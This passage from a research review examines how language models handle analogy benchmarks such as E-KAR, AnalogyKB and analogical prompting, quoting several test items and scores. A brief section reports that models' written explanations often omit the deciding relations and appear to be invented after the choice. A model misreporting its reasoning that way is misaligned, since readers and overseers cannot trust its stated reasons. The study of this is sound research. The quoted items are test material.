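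- D. textbooks : bookstore : printing factory. This has the right relations in the wrong order, since textbooks go from the factory to the shop.

If the relation were only "the second and third things both hold the first", A would be the best answer, because a bus holds passengers more literally than a school holds talents. C is better only if the relation also includes the tea being prepared in one place and then moving to another. This is a small example of Gentner's systematicity, since a connected sequence of events is preferred to an isolated relation. But a solver would probably not think to include the direction of movement before seeing D. This supports the argument by Chalmers and colleagues that what people notice about a thing depends on what they are comparing it with.

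Chen and colleagues divide the solver's task into three steps, which they take from research on the logic of inference. The solver proposes a structure for the source (abduction), puts the terms of an option into it (mapping), and judges whether the result is true (validation). The explanations follow the same pattern.

The benchmark stores a single explanation for each option, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be several good ones. For example, they give two different reasons for rejecting option A. The project page gives the reason above, while the paper says that people change from buses to taxis and also from taxis to buses, whereas tea moves in only one direction. Another possible reason is that a bus does nothing to its passengers that resembles brewing. Having several good explanations makes little difference to the scoring of multiple-choice answers, but it makes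 it hard to mark an explanation by comparing its wording with the stored one. Chen and colleagues computed four such automatic scores and concluded that they were almost meaningless.

### The facts a question turns on

Some two-term questions depend on a single fact, such as that diamond is pure carbon. For "oxygen : ozone" the options are "salt : sodium chloride", "sulfuric acid : sulfur", "graphite : diamond" and "lime water : calcium hydroxide". The two substances in every pair are closely connected, so knowing only that doesn't help a solver choose. The answer is "graphite : diamond", because oxygen and ozone both consist only of the element oxygen, and graphite and diamond both consist only of carbon. Sodium chloride contains two elements, sulfuric acid contains three, and lime water is calcium hydroxide dissolved in water.

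On a conference poster, Chen and colleagues list four kinds of knowledge that the questions demand:

- Linguistic knowledge is about how words behave, for example that "plane" can be the subject of "take off".
- Commonsense knowledge includes what teapots are for.
- Encyclopedic knowledge includes the composition of diamond, or the fact that the sun as well as the moon causes the tides.
- Cultural knowledge includes idioms and history, and the English version has little of it.

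Many questions also require a negated fact, which is knowledge that something is not so. If the source is "door : wood", where the door is made of the wood, the option "car : tires" is tempting because cars have tires. To reject it, the solver must know that a car is not made of tires, which are a part rather than a material. Another of the poster's examples is that "husband" is not a job. People seldom write such facts down, so a model that learns from text usually has to infer them.

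For contrast, the poster shows an item in the older style, "Newton : English", where the right option is "Marx : German". The wrong options, such as "Confucius : Russian" and "Plato : Canadian", are each false by themselves, so the solver can discard them without looking at Newton. In the tea question, the solver has to compare "magazine : bookshelf : reading room" with the tea to see what is wrong with it.

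*Human-Aligned Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) collects thousands of questions from the same exam as a measure of pure reasoning, "without requiring any additional prior knowledge". This probably means that candidates need no specialist training, which is true. But nobody can work out what diamond is made of by reasoning alone, and the team's own annotators had to set aside questions with idioms or classical poetry as specific to Chinese. Educated adults may not count such facts as knowledge because they learned them so long ago, but a model must have learned them too.

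### The relations

Chen and colleagues sorted the relations into five types and 28 subtypes. The extension of a term is the set of things it applies to. "Earth : planet" is a relation of extension because the Earth belongs to the set of planets. Intension concerns the properties of things, such as what they consist of or what they are for.

| Type | Example | Share, Chinese | Share, English |
|---|---|---|---|
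| Semantic (similar or opposite meaning) | clarity : transparency | 8.4% | 4.1% |
| Extension (kinds, parts, members of one class) | Earth : planet | 41.3% | 42.3% |
| Intension (material, function, place and so on) | door : wood | 37.9% | 40.2% |
| Grammar (subject and verb, verb and object) | plane : take off | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| Association (cause, sequence, condition) | lack of water : plants wither | 6.1% | 6.7% |

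The shares are for the test set. Chen and colleagues could assign a relation to every question, but only to 76% of the options.

The most common of the finer relations, with about a quarter of the total, is "corresponds to", which E-KAR defines as terms that "generally correspond to each other". This label shows that two things go together but not how. The classification is therefore weakest for the relations that are hardest to name, which are probably the ones where an analogy demands the most thought. The Google test has no such leftover category because its makers chose the relations first and then looked for words to fit them.

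### Scores in 2022

The simplest solver in the 2022 experiments used word vectors. It took the vector offset of each pair of terms and chose the option whose offset pointed most nearly the same way as the source's:

$$\text{choice} = \underset{i}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \cos(q_1 - q_2,\; a_{i1} - a_{i2})$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the vectors of the source's terms and $a_{i1}$ and $a_{i2}$ those of option $i$. Unlike the method of the Google test, this compares the two offsets directly. For questions with three terms, Chen and colleagues added up the differences of the pairs. If they took the pairs in order, the sum is

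$$(q_1 - q_2) + (q_2 - q_3) + (q_1 - q_3) = 2(q_1 - q_3)$$

and the middle term disappears. On that reading, the solver ignored the teapot altogether and looked only at tea and teacup. Some of the vectors' weakness on E-KAR may come from this way of combining terms.

The other solvers used language models. The best was the large version of RoBERTa, a 2019 model that learned by filling in missing words. The researchers tested it without fine-tuning, using its internal numbers for each term as vectors, and again after fine-tuning it on E-KAR's training questions (1,155 in Chinese and 870 in English). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

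| Solver | SAT | Google | E-KAR, Chinese | E-KAR, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (three kinds) | 41.5–47.7 | 93.2–96.6 | 28.2–31.4 | 25.6–28.2 |
| RoBERTa, not fine-tuned | 45.4 | 93.4 | 44.6 | 39.0 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 51.6 | 96.9 | 50.1 | 46.7 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned, with the source's relation explained | – | – | 54.8 | 50.5 |
| People | – | – | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| People, with the source's relation explained | – | – | 83.3 | 83.3 |

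The SAT column covers analogies from the American college entrance exam. The Google scores are higher than those in the previous section because this version of the test offers a few options per question instead of a whole vocabulary. Guessing gets 25% on E-KAR on average, and would usually get between 20% and 30% on the 262 English questions, so the vectors' English scores are no better than guessing. The best vectors did slightly better on the Chinese questions, though the same vectors were nearly perfect on the Google test.

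The human score is the average of three students, who answered 100 randomly chosen questions in each language. The sampling error for 100 questions is about ±8 points, and three students represent exam takers poorly. These weaknesses matter little when the best model trails the students by nearly 28 points, but they would matter for a later model that scored in the seventies.

Telling the solver how the source terms are related raised the models' scores by about five points. The gain was between 3.8 and 5.9 points in all six comparisons (three models in two languages), so it is probably real. But it is surprisingly small. If finding the relation were the main difficulty, a model given the relation should have scored far above 55%. Much of the difficulty must lie in deciding whether each option fits. People gained 5.5 points, but they were answering the same questions a second time, which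 may explain part of their gain.

Chen and colleagues also examined which Chinese questions the fine-tuned RoBERTa got wrong. It did worst on relations of extension, with 40.3% correct, and best on relations of intension, with 56.8%. The three finer relations with the most errors were kinds, parts, and members of the same class. Chen and colleagues attribute these errors to missing commonsense and encyclopedic knowledge, but if that were the cause, questions about what things are made of, what they do and where they are should have been the hardest, and they were the easiest. More likely, the model had trouble telling relations apart. Any model of that period could connect a steering wheel with a car, but to answer the question it had to distinguish a part of a car (a steering wheel) from a kind of car (a sedan), and both of these relations from that between two members of one class (a shoe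 and a sock).

### What the written explanations add

Chen and colleagues trained another copy of RoBERTa on questions with the human explanations attached. It answered 97.7% of test questions correctly in both languages when they also came with human explanations. Without them, the same model answered only 29.1% correctly in Chinese and 25.6% in English. It had learned to rely on the explanations and made almost no use of the terms.

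The 97.7% accuracy therefore mostly reflects how clearly the explanations reveal the answer. About 90% of the explanations of wrong options contain a negated statement, for example that neither salt nor sodium chloride consists of only one element. Chen and colleagues suspected that the model was relying on the word "not", so they deleted every clause containing the Chinese word *bù* ("not") from the test explanations. Accuracy fell only to 92.5%, and they concluded that the model did not depend much on negation.

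The deletion leaves other clues in place. Chinese has other negating words, such as *méi*, and an explanation that has lost a clause is noticeably shorter. More importantly, only the right option's explanation repeats the relation in the source's explanation ("both consist of one element"). A program that picked the explanation most similar to the source's might do very well without any knowledge of ozone.

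Chen and colleagues then trained two text-generating language models, BART and T5, to write the explanations. The models saw the question and its options but not the answer. The best generated explanations raised the reading model's accuracy from 29.1% to 38.8% in Chinese and from 25.6% to 34.1% in English, still far below 97.7%.

The researchers read 100 of the larger BART's sentences. Some contained false statements. Others used common patterns, such as "term 1 is a term 2", whatever the terms were. The clearest difference from the human explanations was that the model rarely used negation. Only 14.9% of its Chinese explanations of wrong options and 22.1% of its English ones contained a negation, compared with about 90% of the human ones. Three of the four options in every question are wrong, so the model was accepting most of the wrong ones. The figures rose to 21.3% and 38.6% when the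 researchers supplied the human explanation of the source's relation, so part of the problem was that the model did not know which relation to deny.

In the ozone question these errors reinforced each other. BART wrote that ozone is a kind of oxygen and, for option A, that sodium chloride is a kind of salt. Chen and colleagues count both statements as false, though the second is true in the chemist's sense of "salt". If the relation really were "is a kind of", option A would be a good answer, so the mistake about ozone meant that a true statement about sodium chloride led the model towards the wrong option.

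### Does a written explanation show the process?

Even good explanations would not show how the solver reached the answer. Chen and colleagues point out that people solve these questions by trial and error, proposing a relation, finding that it fits two options or none, and adjusting it. The annotators wrote down only the end result, so a model trained on their explanations learns what a finished justification looks like without any examples of abandoned attempts.

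In the 2022 design, the explanation comes before the answer, so the researchers can replace it and see whether the choice changes. They couldn't do this if the model were justifying an answer it had already given. Replacing the explanations changed the choices a lot, so they strongly influenced the model that read them. But a different model wrote the explanations, so the results don't show whether a single model doing both would rely on what it writes.

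*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) examines a model's internal activations rather than the sentences it writes. The experiment used 868 E-KAR questions and Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. At each layer, the researchers recorded the activations for the source pair and for the correct option, then computed the Dirichlet energy between the two, which falls as the activations become more alike. The energy fell from layer to layer, and in the later layers the model's probability for the correct option rose.

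The order of events fits the idea that the model first lines up the two pairs and then answers. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the experiment compares the source only with the correct option. If the wrong options drew closer to the source at the same rate, the fall in energy would be a general feature of how the model processes word pairs and would not explain its choice. The results also don't include how often Gemma chose correctly.

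### Newer models

No one seems to have published the accuracy of a 2025 or 2026 model at choosing among E-KAR's options. The latest figures on Wizwand's *Analogy Generation on E-KAR (test)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, are from May 2023. They are for producing analogies rather than choosing them, so they can't be compared directly with RoBERTa's 50%. Without any examples in the prompt, OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 61% and ChatGPT 58%. (The researchers behind AnalogyKB, a large collection of analogies, raised such scores with extra examples.)

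A high score from a new model would be hard to interpret, because any model trained on enough of the web may have seen the questions and answers. The exam questions were public before Chen and colleagues collected them, and Jiangjie Chen has since released the answers to both test sets on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, in *ekar_english* and *ekar_chinese*.

There is evidence that this can matter from a different kind of Chinese puzzle, the *xiehouyu*, a two-part saying in which the first part works as a riddle and the second as its answer, often through a pun. In the well-known "Confucius moving house: nothing but books", the word for "books" sounds like the word for "lose". *Reasoning or Memorization* (2026) compares how well models handle rare existing sayings and newly written ones. Three leading models chose the correct answer for more than 80% of the new sayings, so they can work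 some of them out. But for most of the leading Chinese models, accuracy on the two sets differed by at least 20 points, which suggests memorisation. Nobody has published newly written E-KAR-style questions that would allow the same comparison.

The closest substitute is a collection by Qiu and colleagues of 2,407 analogy questions from the same exam. Millions of people take the exam each year, and most of them practise on websites that record how many users get each question right. Qiu and colleagues could therefore compare models with far more people than three students. The table sorts the questions by people's success rate and gives the percentages that three models got right in spring 2025.

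| People's success rate | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 42.6 | 27.8 | 29.6 |
| 20–40% | 54.9 | 37.3 | 31.8 |
| 40–60% | 65.9 | 56.7 | 41.2 |
| 60–80% | 74.4 | 66.4 | 51.1 |
| 80–100% | 88.7 | 81.7 | 66.6 |
| All questions | 74.3 | 65.2 | 51.4 |

Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that models lag well behind people holds for the picture puzzles in their collection, but the analogy scores don't support it for the best models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini scored within or above the human range in every row, while OpenAI's older GPT-4o fell short on the easier questions. The rows for hard questions make the models look somewhat better than they are. Questions that fewer than 20% of people get right usually have a very tempting wrong option, and blind guessing would beat people on them by scoring 25%. These options also misled the models, whose mistakes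 on harder questions more often matched the wrong option that people favour.

All twelve models in the study did worse on analogies than on the exam's questions about definitions and logic. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, scored 90.3% on definitions and 85.8% on logic. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models understand the terms poorly and have trouble transferring relations from one set of terms to another. A simpler difference is that definition questions include the definition and logic questions include their premises, while analogy questions give only a few words and leave the solver to supply the rest.

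In the same month, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) reported much higher scores in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*. They tested seven models on questions from several exams, including the Chinese one, and the models scored between 83% and 91% on the 379 questions labelled "analogical". The model o4-mini got 86% on these and 65% on the questions of Qiu and colleagues, which look more like E-KAR. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 85% and 58%. The difference is probably due to the label, which a language model proposed and people checked. It seems to cover puzzles about decoding invented languages, which need few facts. The same model's scores on two tests of "analogical reasoning" can thus differ by more than 25 points.

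Stronger models have come out since both studies, so current models can do at least this well. The results show that by 2025 the best models did about as well as an ordinary candidate on this kind of question, although it is unknown how much of that came from remembering old exam papers.

### When every option is plausible

E-KAR's distractors are tempting, but each question still has one official answer. Das and Balke (2025), in *From Prototypical to Relational*, built a test in which all four options are defensible, because the usual format had become too easy for large models. GPT-4 beat the human average on the SAT analogies by a wide margin.

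One of Das and Balke's questions is "Washington : United States of America", with the options "Seoul : South Korea", "Moroni : Comoros", "Kingstown : Saint Vincent" and "Ottawa : Canada". Every option pairs a capital with its country, the only relation between them that the Google test would cover. Das and Balke reasoned that a pair usually has several relations, and that the best option shares the most important ones. London, for example, is the capital of England, its largest city and its financial centre.

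To find the relations, they took 584 pairs from existing collections, including the capitals in the Google test, and retrieved Wikipedia sentences that mention both terms. They had GPT-4.1 list the relations in those sentences and removed duplicates, opinions and vague entries by hand, which left five or six relations per pair on average. Then they had the model look at the relations in small groups and pick the most and the least relevant in each. The score of relation $i$ for pair $a$ is

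$$S_a(i) = P_{\text{most}}(i) - P_{\text{least}}(i) + \varphi, \qquad \varphi > 1$$

where the two $P$ terms are how often the model picked the relation as most and as least relevant, and $\varphi$ is a constant that keeps the score positive. The match between the source $a$ and an option $b$ is the sum over the relations they share:

$$\text{overlap}(a,b) = \sum_{i \,\in\, r_a \cap r_b} S_a(i)\, S_b(i)$$

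The option with the largest overlap is the "relational" answer. Das and Balke also computed two alternative answers to each question. One is the option whose Wikipedia sentences are most similar to the source's. The other is the "prototypical" answer, the most typical example of the relation, which they estimated from word vectors. For Washington, the relational answer is Seoul and the prototypical answer is Ottawa, which ChatGPT with GPT-4.1 chose.

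Across 1,210 questions, the models chose the relational answer only slightly more often than they would have by guessing. The table shows how often they chose it, in percent, when the prompt contained only the question.

| Model | Relational answer | Most similar sentences | Most prototypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.6 | 39.8 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 41.8 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.2 | 48.4 | 52.9 |
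| Llama 3 70B | 29.0 | 43.9 | 47.7 |

Das and Balke conclude that the models rely on typical examples and surface similarity and lack deeper relational reasoning. The pattern is consistent across models, and they probably have something like a preference for famous examples. It is less clear whether that preference is a mistake, because the study does not include human answers to the 1,210 questions. The only human check was on the ranking of relations for 12 country–capital pairs, where GPT-4.1 agreed with seven experts more closely than paid online workers did.

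The Washington question shows why human answers would matter. Washington and Ottawa are capitals that are not their countries' largest cities, but Seoul is the largest city in South Korea. A person who knows this has a good relational reason to choose Ottawa, the answer that the study treats as merely typical. The formula again misses a negated fact, because it adds up only the relations that both pairs have.

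The formula also favours pairs with long lists of relations. Every score is positive, so each additional shared relation raises the total, even if it has nothing to do with the others. Under Gentner's systematicity principle, such an isolated relation would count for little. Testing whether models prefer connected relations would require recording which relations depend on which.

In one version of their prompt, Das and Balke listed the source's relations with their importance and asked the model to work out each option's relations, compare them and add up the scores. This raised Llama 2 70B from 22.1% to 31.2%, but GPT-4.1 only from 29.6% to 30.9%. The task was harder than it looks because the tested model had to reproduce lists that another model had drawn up from Wikipedia sentences the tested model could not see. Low agreement may therefore come from differences in the lists rather than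 mistakes in the comparison.

The models also had to explain their choices. Much as Chen and colleagues had found three years earlier, the explanations were fluent but often left out the relations that were supposed to decide the question. For a pair linked by "capital of", models would cite geographical closeness or cultural similarity, even when the prompt had told them to compare relations. Das and Balke take this as a sign that the models made up their reasons after choosing.

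Qiu and colleagues tested a related suspicion, which they call "fake reasoning", on their whole collection of exam questions. They added to the prompt either a summary of how people solve each type of question or a summary the model had written itself. The human summaries raised GPT-4o's score by about 3.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 1.9. The models' own summaries lowered the scores of three of the four models by 0.5 to 2.8 points and raised only Gemini's. Qiu and colleagues infer that these models do not reason according to their stated understanding of the questions. The changes are small, though, and general advice may be of little use to a solver who already knows the format.

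## AnalogyKB: giving models more facts and relations

Chen and colleagues thought that models failed on E-KAR largely because they lacked commonsense and encyclopedic knowledge. If so, supplying that knowledge should fix the failures. Researchers have tried training models on large collections of facts, adding facts to the prompt, and asking models to write down relevant information before they answer.

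### Building a million analogies

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ANALOGYKB*, used training to give models more facts and relations. They started from two knowledge graphs, which are databases that store each fact as two things and the relation between them, such as "electron, orbit, nucleus". They took 20 million pairs of things under 813 relations from Wikidata, which holds encyclopedic facts about people, places and works, and 100,000 pairs under 27 relations from ConceptNet, which holds everyday knowledge.

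Any two pairs with the same relation make an analogy, such as "up is to down as high is to low". Less obvious analogies join pairs whose relations differ. For example, "Tim Cook is to Apple as Joe Biden is to USA", which dates from Biden's presidency, connects "chief executive officer" with "head of state". Yuan and colleagues call such relations analogous because a more general relation, "head of organization", covers both.

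The 840 relations form about 352,000 possible pairs, too many to check by hand. For each relation, the team picked the 20 others with the most similar vectors and asked OpenAI's InstructGPT which of those could form an analogy with it. InstructGPT proposed 284 pairs, but annotators accepted only 97. InstructGPT tended to propose relations that were merely similar, such as "operator" for "chief executive officer".

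Two automatic rules removed most of the mistakes. The first kept a combination only if InstructGPT had chosen each relation for the other, which left 139. The second kept a combination only if InstructGPT could name a more general relation covering both, which left 103. Together the rules removed 181 wrong combinations and none of the right ones. Two volunteers then deleted the remaining mistakes and added some combinations that InstructGPT had missed, which again left 103.

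The finished collection contains 1,032,040 pairs under 943 headings, made up of the 840 single relations and the 103 combinations. Any two pairs under the same heading make an analogy, so there are many more than a million possible analogies. Annotators judged about 97% of a sample to be valid.

### Questions written for schoolchildren and college applicants

Yuan and colleagues tested how this collection affected performance on E-KAR, on multiple-choice versions of the Google test and BATS, and on three sets of questions written for students. The SAT set has 374 questions, mostly from the American college entrance exam. UNIT 2 and UNIT 4 come from a website for learning English. According to *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV*, UNIT 2 is for pupils from about age nine, and UNIT 4 has five levels of difficulty, the highest matching the entrance exam for American graduate schools.

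One SAT question asks which pair is most like "word : language". The options are "paint : portrait", "poetry : rhythm", "note : music", "tale : story" and "week : year". The answer is "note : music", although "week : year" is also similar, since a year consists of weeks much as a language consists of words. "Note : music" may be the better match because people combine notes, like words, to express something, which they don't do with weeks. The facts involved are common knowledge, and the hard part is seeing that "consists of" is too coarse a description of the relation.

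### What the training changed

The team made 10,000 multiple-choice questions from AnalogyKB, half with the same relation on both sides of the analogy and half with analogous relations. They trained the large version of RoBERTa on these questions and then on a small practice set from the tests. They trained the comparison model, also RoBERTa, only on the practice set. The last column of the table gives the share of each test's analogies for which AnalogyKB contains both pairs. All figures are percentages.

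| Test | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with AnalogyKB | People | Covered by AnalogyKB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-KAR | 46.7 | 53.4 | 77.8 | 29.0 |
| SAT | 51.6 | 59.1 | 57.0 | 34.7 |
| UNIT 4 | 40.0 | 76.2 | 66.7 | 41.5 |
| UNIT 2 | 46.1 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 52.3 |
| BATS | 78.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| Google | 96.9 | 97.8 | 99.4 | 98.5 |
| Average | 59.9 | 77.4 | 78.9 | – |

On average, the trained model scored nearly as high as people. It beat them on three tests, including UNIT 4 by 9.5 points, and this made up for trailing them by 24 points on E-KAR. Without E-KAR, the model would have averaged 82.2% and people 79.1%. The average also gives all six tests equal weight, although plain word vectors score above 96% on the Google questions. The human scores come from different groups in different studies, so their average doesn't describe any one group. DeBERTa-v3, a somewhat newer model, showed the same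 pattern, averaging 78.1% overall and 53.1% on E-KAR.

The last column gives some evidence that missing knowledge was the problem. AnalogyKB covers E-KAR and the SAT least well, and training on it helped much less there than on UNIT 2 and UNIT 4. The Google test had almost no room for improvement. Yuan and colleagues checked that their 10,000 training questions included none of the test questions, so the model was not simply remembering answers.

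Other results in the same paper fit the idea badly. RoBERTa scored only about 50% on UNIT 2 and 46% on UNIT 4 after training on AnalogyKB alone, and 46% and 40% after training on the practice questions alone. Training on both raised the scores to 87% and 76%. The practice sets have only 24 questions for UNIT 2 and 48 for UNIT 4, so they cannot have added many facts about the world. More likely, they showed the model what kind of match counts as correct on these tests, and the 10,000 AnalogyKB questions had prepared it to learn that quickly.

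The comparison model was also weaker than it needed to be. RoBERTa scored 46.1% on UNIT 2 after training on the practice set, but comparing the offsets of its word vectors gives 58.3%. So part of the 41-point rise is accuracy that RoBERTa could already reach with its word vectors.

The team also tested ERNIE and LUKE, two language models with built-in facts about people, places and other entities. ERNIE averaged 52.0% and LUKE 52.6%, both below plain RoBERTa. Adding facts about entities evidently does not improve a model's answers by itself.

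To see which part of AnalogyKB mattered, Yuan and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions that all had the same relation on both sides. Without practice in matching different relations, it scored about 71% instead of 87% on the school questions in UNIT 2, and 63% instead of 76% on those in UNIT 4. On E-KAR and the SAT, it lost only about two points. Training on random pairs presented as analogies lowered the average score to 30%. Leaving out the filters also hurt performance, because about 63% of the resulting questions were not analogies.

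The wrong options in AnalogyKB's questions may explain why E-KAR scores barely changed. The team drew these options from relations that cannot be analogous to the one in the question. If the source is "Tim Cook : Apple", a wrong option might be "left : right", which a solver can dismiss without close comparison. E-KAR's wrong options include the right relations in the wrong order, or a part where the source has a material. A model can practise on thousands of AnalogyKB questions without having to make such distinctions. Training on harder wrong options would test this explanation.

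AnalogyKB also has a limit that more data of the same kind would not remove. Each entry contains a single relation, or a match between two, whereas Gentner's theory is about connected systems of relations. Yuan and colleagues give the example of an engineer who learns about the eye from a camera. The aperture corresponds to the pupil because both let light in, and the black paint inside the camera corresponds to the choroid, a layer of the eye, because both absorb light and prevent reflections. The analogy explains the eye because these matches are connected. They also concede that a model trained on AnalogyKB would struggle to compare protein synthesis to a factory assembly line, since neither of its data sources covers biology or industry in enough depth.

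### Larger models with retrieved examples

The paper's other main task was to complete "A is to B as C is to what?" without answer choices. Three annotators judged the answers to samples of 100 questions, so the scores aren't comparable with those above.

The team trained a version of T5 with 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on a million items from AnalogyKB, and its score on E-KAR questions rose from 13% to 57%. More data and a larger model both helped. The score reached only 30% with 100,000 items, and a version with 220 million parameters reached only 22%. The trained model completed "electron is to nucleus as earth is to" with "sun", and "electron is to electric force as earth is to" with "gravity". It was less reliable with adjectives, and completed "meticulous is to careful as ascetic is to" with "asceticism".

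InstructGPT and ChatGPT, two OpenAI models from 2022, were too large for the team to train. Instead, the team searched AnalogyKB for the eight analogies most similar to each question and put them in the prompt as examples.

| Prompt | InstructGPT, E-KAR | ChatGPT, E-KAR | InstructGPT, SAT | ChatGPT, SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 61 | 58 | 60 | 78 |
| Examples written by people | 68 | 64 | 74 | 80 |
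| Examples from AnalogyKB | 75 | 69 | 85 | 91 |

About half of the gain on E-KAR came from having any examples at all. AnalogyKB's examples did better than human examples in every column, but with 100 questions per test, the difference of five to seven answers on E-KAR could be partly luck.

The examples probably helped by showing the models what a good answer looks like. The evidence comes from SCAN, a test of 449 analogies from metaphor and science. One compares an argument to a war, with the debater corresponding to the combatant and the topic to the battleground. AnalogyKB covers only 2.67% of SCAN, so it can't have supplied many of the necessary facts. Its examples still raised the share of InstructGPT's answers that matched the expected word from 3.3% to 15.3%.

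### Telling the model what it needs to know

A prompt can also include knowledge about the question itself. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues (2024) built about 15,000 multiple-choice questions for *Exploring the Abilities of Large Language Models to Solve Proportional Analogies*. One such question is "oxygen is to gas as what is to what?", where "aluminum is to metal" is a good answer because both pairs link a thing to its type. They compared adding solved examples, structured knowledge from existing collections, and targeted knowledge, such as the relation between the two terms in the question.

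Targeted knowledge helped most. Even so, the best model answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

This agrees with the E-KAR experiments, in which naming the source's relation helped the models a little but left them far behind people. A model given many facts still has to pick out the relevant ones. Naming the relation removes that step, but the model still has to work out which option fits.

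### Examples that the model recalls for itself

Large models have been trained on far more information than AnalogyKB contains, so perhaps they only need a prompt to use it. *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests this idea with analogical prompting, in which a model is prompted to recall and solve a few relevant problems before solving the given one, all in one reply. The method needs no examples written by people.

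The method addresses retrieval, a step that most analogy tests skip. According to the survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a language model's possible sources come from its training data and sometimes from a database it can search.

Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant or Random*, illustrate the method with a question that asks for the fiftieth term of an arithmetic sequence whose second term is 2 and whose ninth is 30. The model first recalls a sequence that starts at 3 and goes up by 4, and works out that its tenth term is 39. It then applies the same formula to the original question and correctly gets 194. The two problems share a topic, wording and method, so Gentner would call them literally similar. A problem like this is much easier to recall than the solar system is for someone thinking about an atom.

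Yasunaga and colleagues found that their method beat both simply telling the model to think step by step and giving it solved examples. They attributed this to the relevance of the problems the model recalled. Qin and colleagues tested that explanation by asking GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to recall other things instead of relevant problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school maths problems (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH) and five tasks about logic, time and sorting from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

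| What the model had to recall | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant problems | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| Problems "not applicable" to the question | 75.5 | 36.1 | 61.9 |
| Random problems of the same type | 75.1 | 36.3 | 60.4 |
| Random problems of another type | 76.3 | 34.1 | 56.4 |
| Biology problems | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

On both maths tests, recalling biology examples, such as how photosynthesis works, helped the model more than recalling similar maths problems. The model had followed its instructions, since the relevant examples scored much higher for similarity in meaning to the question (.48) than the biology examples did (.09). Relevant examples did best only on BIG-Bench Hard, by a small margin.

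Qin and colleagues suspected that relevant examples were harder to solve and so more often wrong. They checked 50 relevant and 50 random recalled MATH examples by hand, and found that 62% of the relevant ones and 86% of the random maths problems had correct solutions. They then put the recalled examples into a fresh prompt with GPT-4's answers, which were mostly right, in place of the original ones. Scores rose on both maths tests, and the team concluded that the examples' correctness matters but their relevance does not.

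Their results support only part of this. Once GPT-4 had corrected the examples, relevant ones gave 44.4% on MATH, compared with 41.2% for the "not applicable" ones and 40.0% for random maths. On the easier GSM8K, all three scored about the same. So relevance may well help on hard problems if the model solves its own examples correctly. But correctness doesn't fully explain the results either, because replacing the answers in relevant examples with random numbers lowered scores by only about one point, from 71.2% to 70.0% on GSM8K and from 37.0% to 36.0% on MATH.

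The practical advice is better supported. Qin and colleagues had the model write a few random problems once, checked them by hand, and reused them for every question. With five biology problems, GPT-3.5 scored 77.9% on GSM8K, more than six percentage points above analogical prompting, which has the model write new examples for each question. Four open models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families also did worse with relevant examples than with irrelevant ones.

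### What the recalling does

If the content of the examples matters so little, the benefit may come from writing them. *Not the Example, but the Process* (Gwak, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared models that wrote an example and solved the question in one reply with the same models given their own example afterwards, as if someone else had prepared it. GPT-4.1 scored 48.8% on GSM8K with no example, 57.9% when it wrote one in the same reply, and 49.1% when it only read one. All five models did best when they wrote the example in the same reply. More examples didn't change this. With four examples instead of one, Llama 3.3 70B rose from 35.2% to 38.2% when it wrote them and fell from 33.6% to 32.4% when it read them.

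These scores are oddly low. Llama 3.1 8B got at most 16.5% on GSM8K in this study, but at least 74.8% with every prompt that Qin and colleagues tried. Gwak and colleagues' prompts probably led the models to answer without writing out their working. If so, composing and solving an example may have helped by making the model write some steps first. This would also explain why Qin and colleagues, whose models wrote out their solutions anyway, found that examples worked just as well when the model only read them.

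Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared eight prompting methods under identical conditions on ten multiple-choice tests in subjects such as physics, medicine and maths. For eight models that do not reason at length before answering, analogical prompting raised the average score from 48.3% to 53.0%. Simply telling the models to think step by step raised it to 52.7%, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. For four open models that already reason at length (OpenAI's GPT-OSS models and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family), analogical prompting scored 70.5% and a plain question 70.8%. Recalling an analogous problem thus seems to help by getting a model to reason, which these four models already do by default.

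One method asks the model to write a background document and then answer from it. This comes closest to testing whether a model only needs to be reminded of what it knows. It lowered the reasoning models' average from 70.8% to 67.9% and did worse than asking the question directly in 29 of 40 comparisons. Preet and colleagues think this is because the document replaces the context of the question, while the other methods only add an instruction.

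The result for analogical prompting calls for some caution. Preet and colleagues used the published template, whose wording comes from maths, without adapting it. They also found that reading the first answer in a reply rather than the last, which confuses the recalled examples with the real answer, changed the method's score by more than 30 points. Earlier studies with careless scoring could therefore have been badly wrong in either direction. None of the ten tests consists of analogy questions. Despite the method's name, researchers have tried it mostly on maths, code and general knowledge, where a model can often do without an analogy.

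### Training the skill instead of the facts

Other researchers have tried to train models directly to use analogies. *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?* (2023) introduced a training objective for word analogies that are harder than those in BATS and closer to the ones psychologists give to people. Models learned from it and did not get worse at related tasks.

Zhou, Jain and colleagues (2025) move further from the word-pair format in *Self-supervised Analogical Learning using Language Models*. They observe that models often fail on an unfamiliar case even when they can solve a more common one that requires exactly the same reasoning. They trained models to carry a symbolic solution over from a case they could solve to a rarer one. The trained models beat the originals by 2% to 20% on several tests, including GSM8K and StrategyQA, whose questions don't spell out the steps needed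 to answer them. On this account, the model already has a method that would work but doesn't apply it. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) examines this kind of failure inside the models, using pairs from AnalogyKB.

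## Models that know the facts and still miss the analogy

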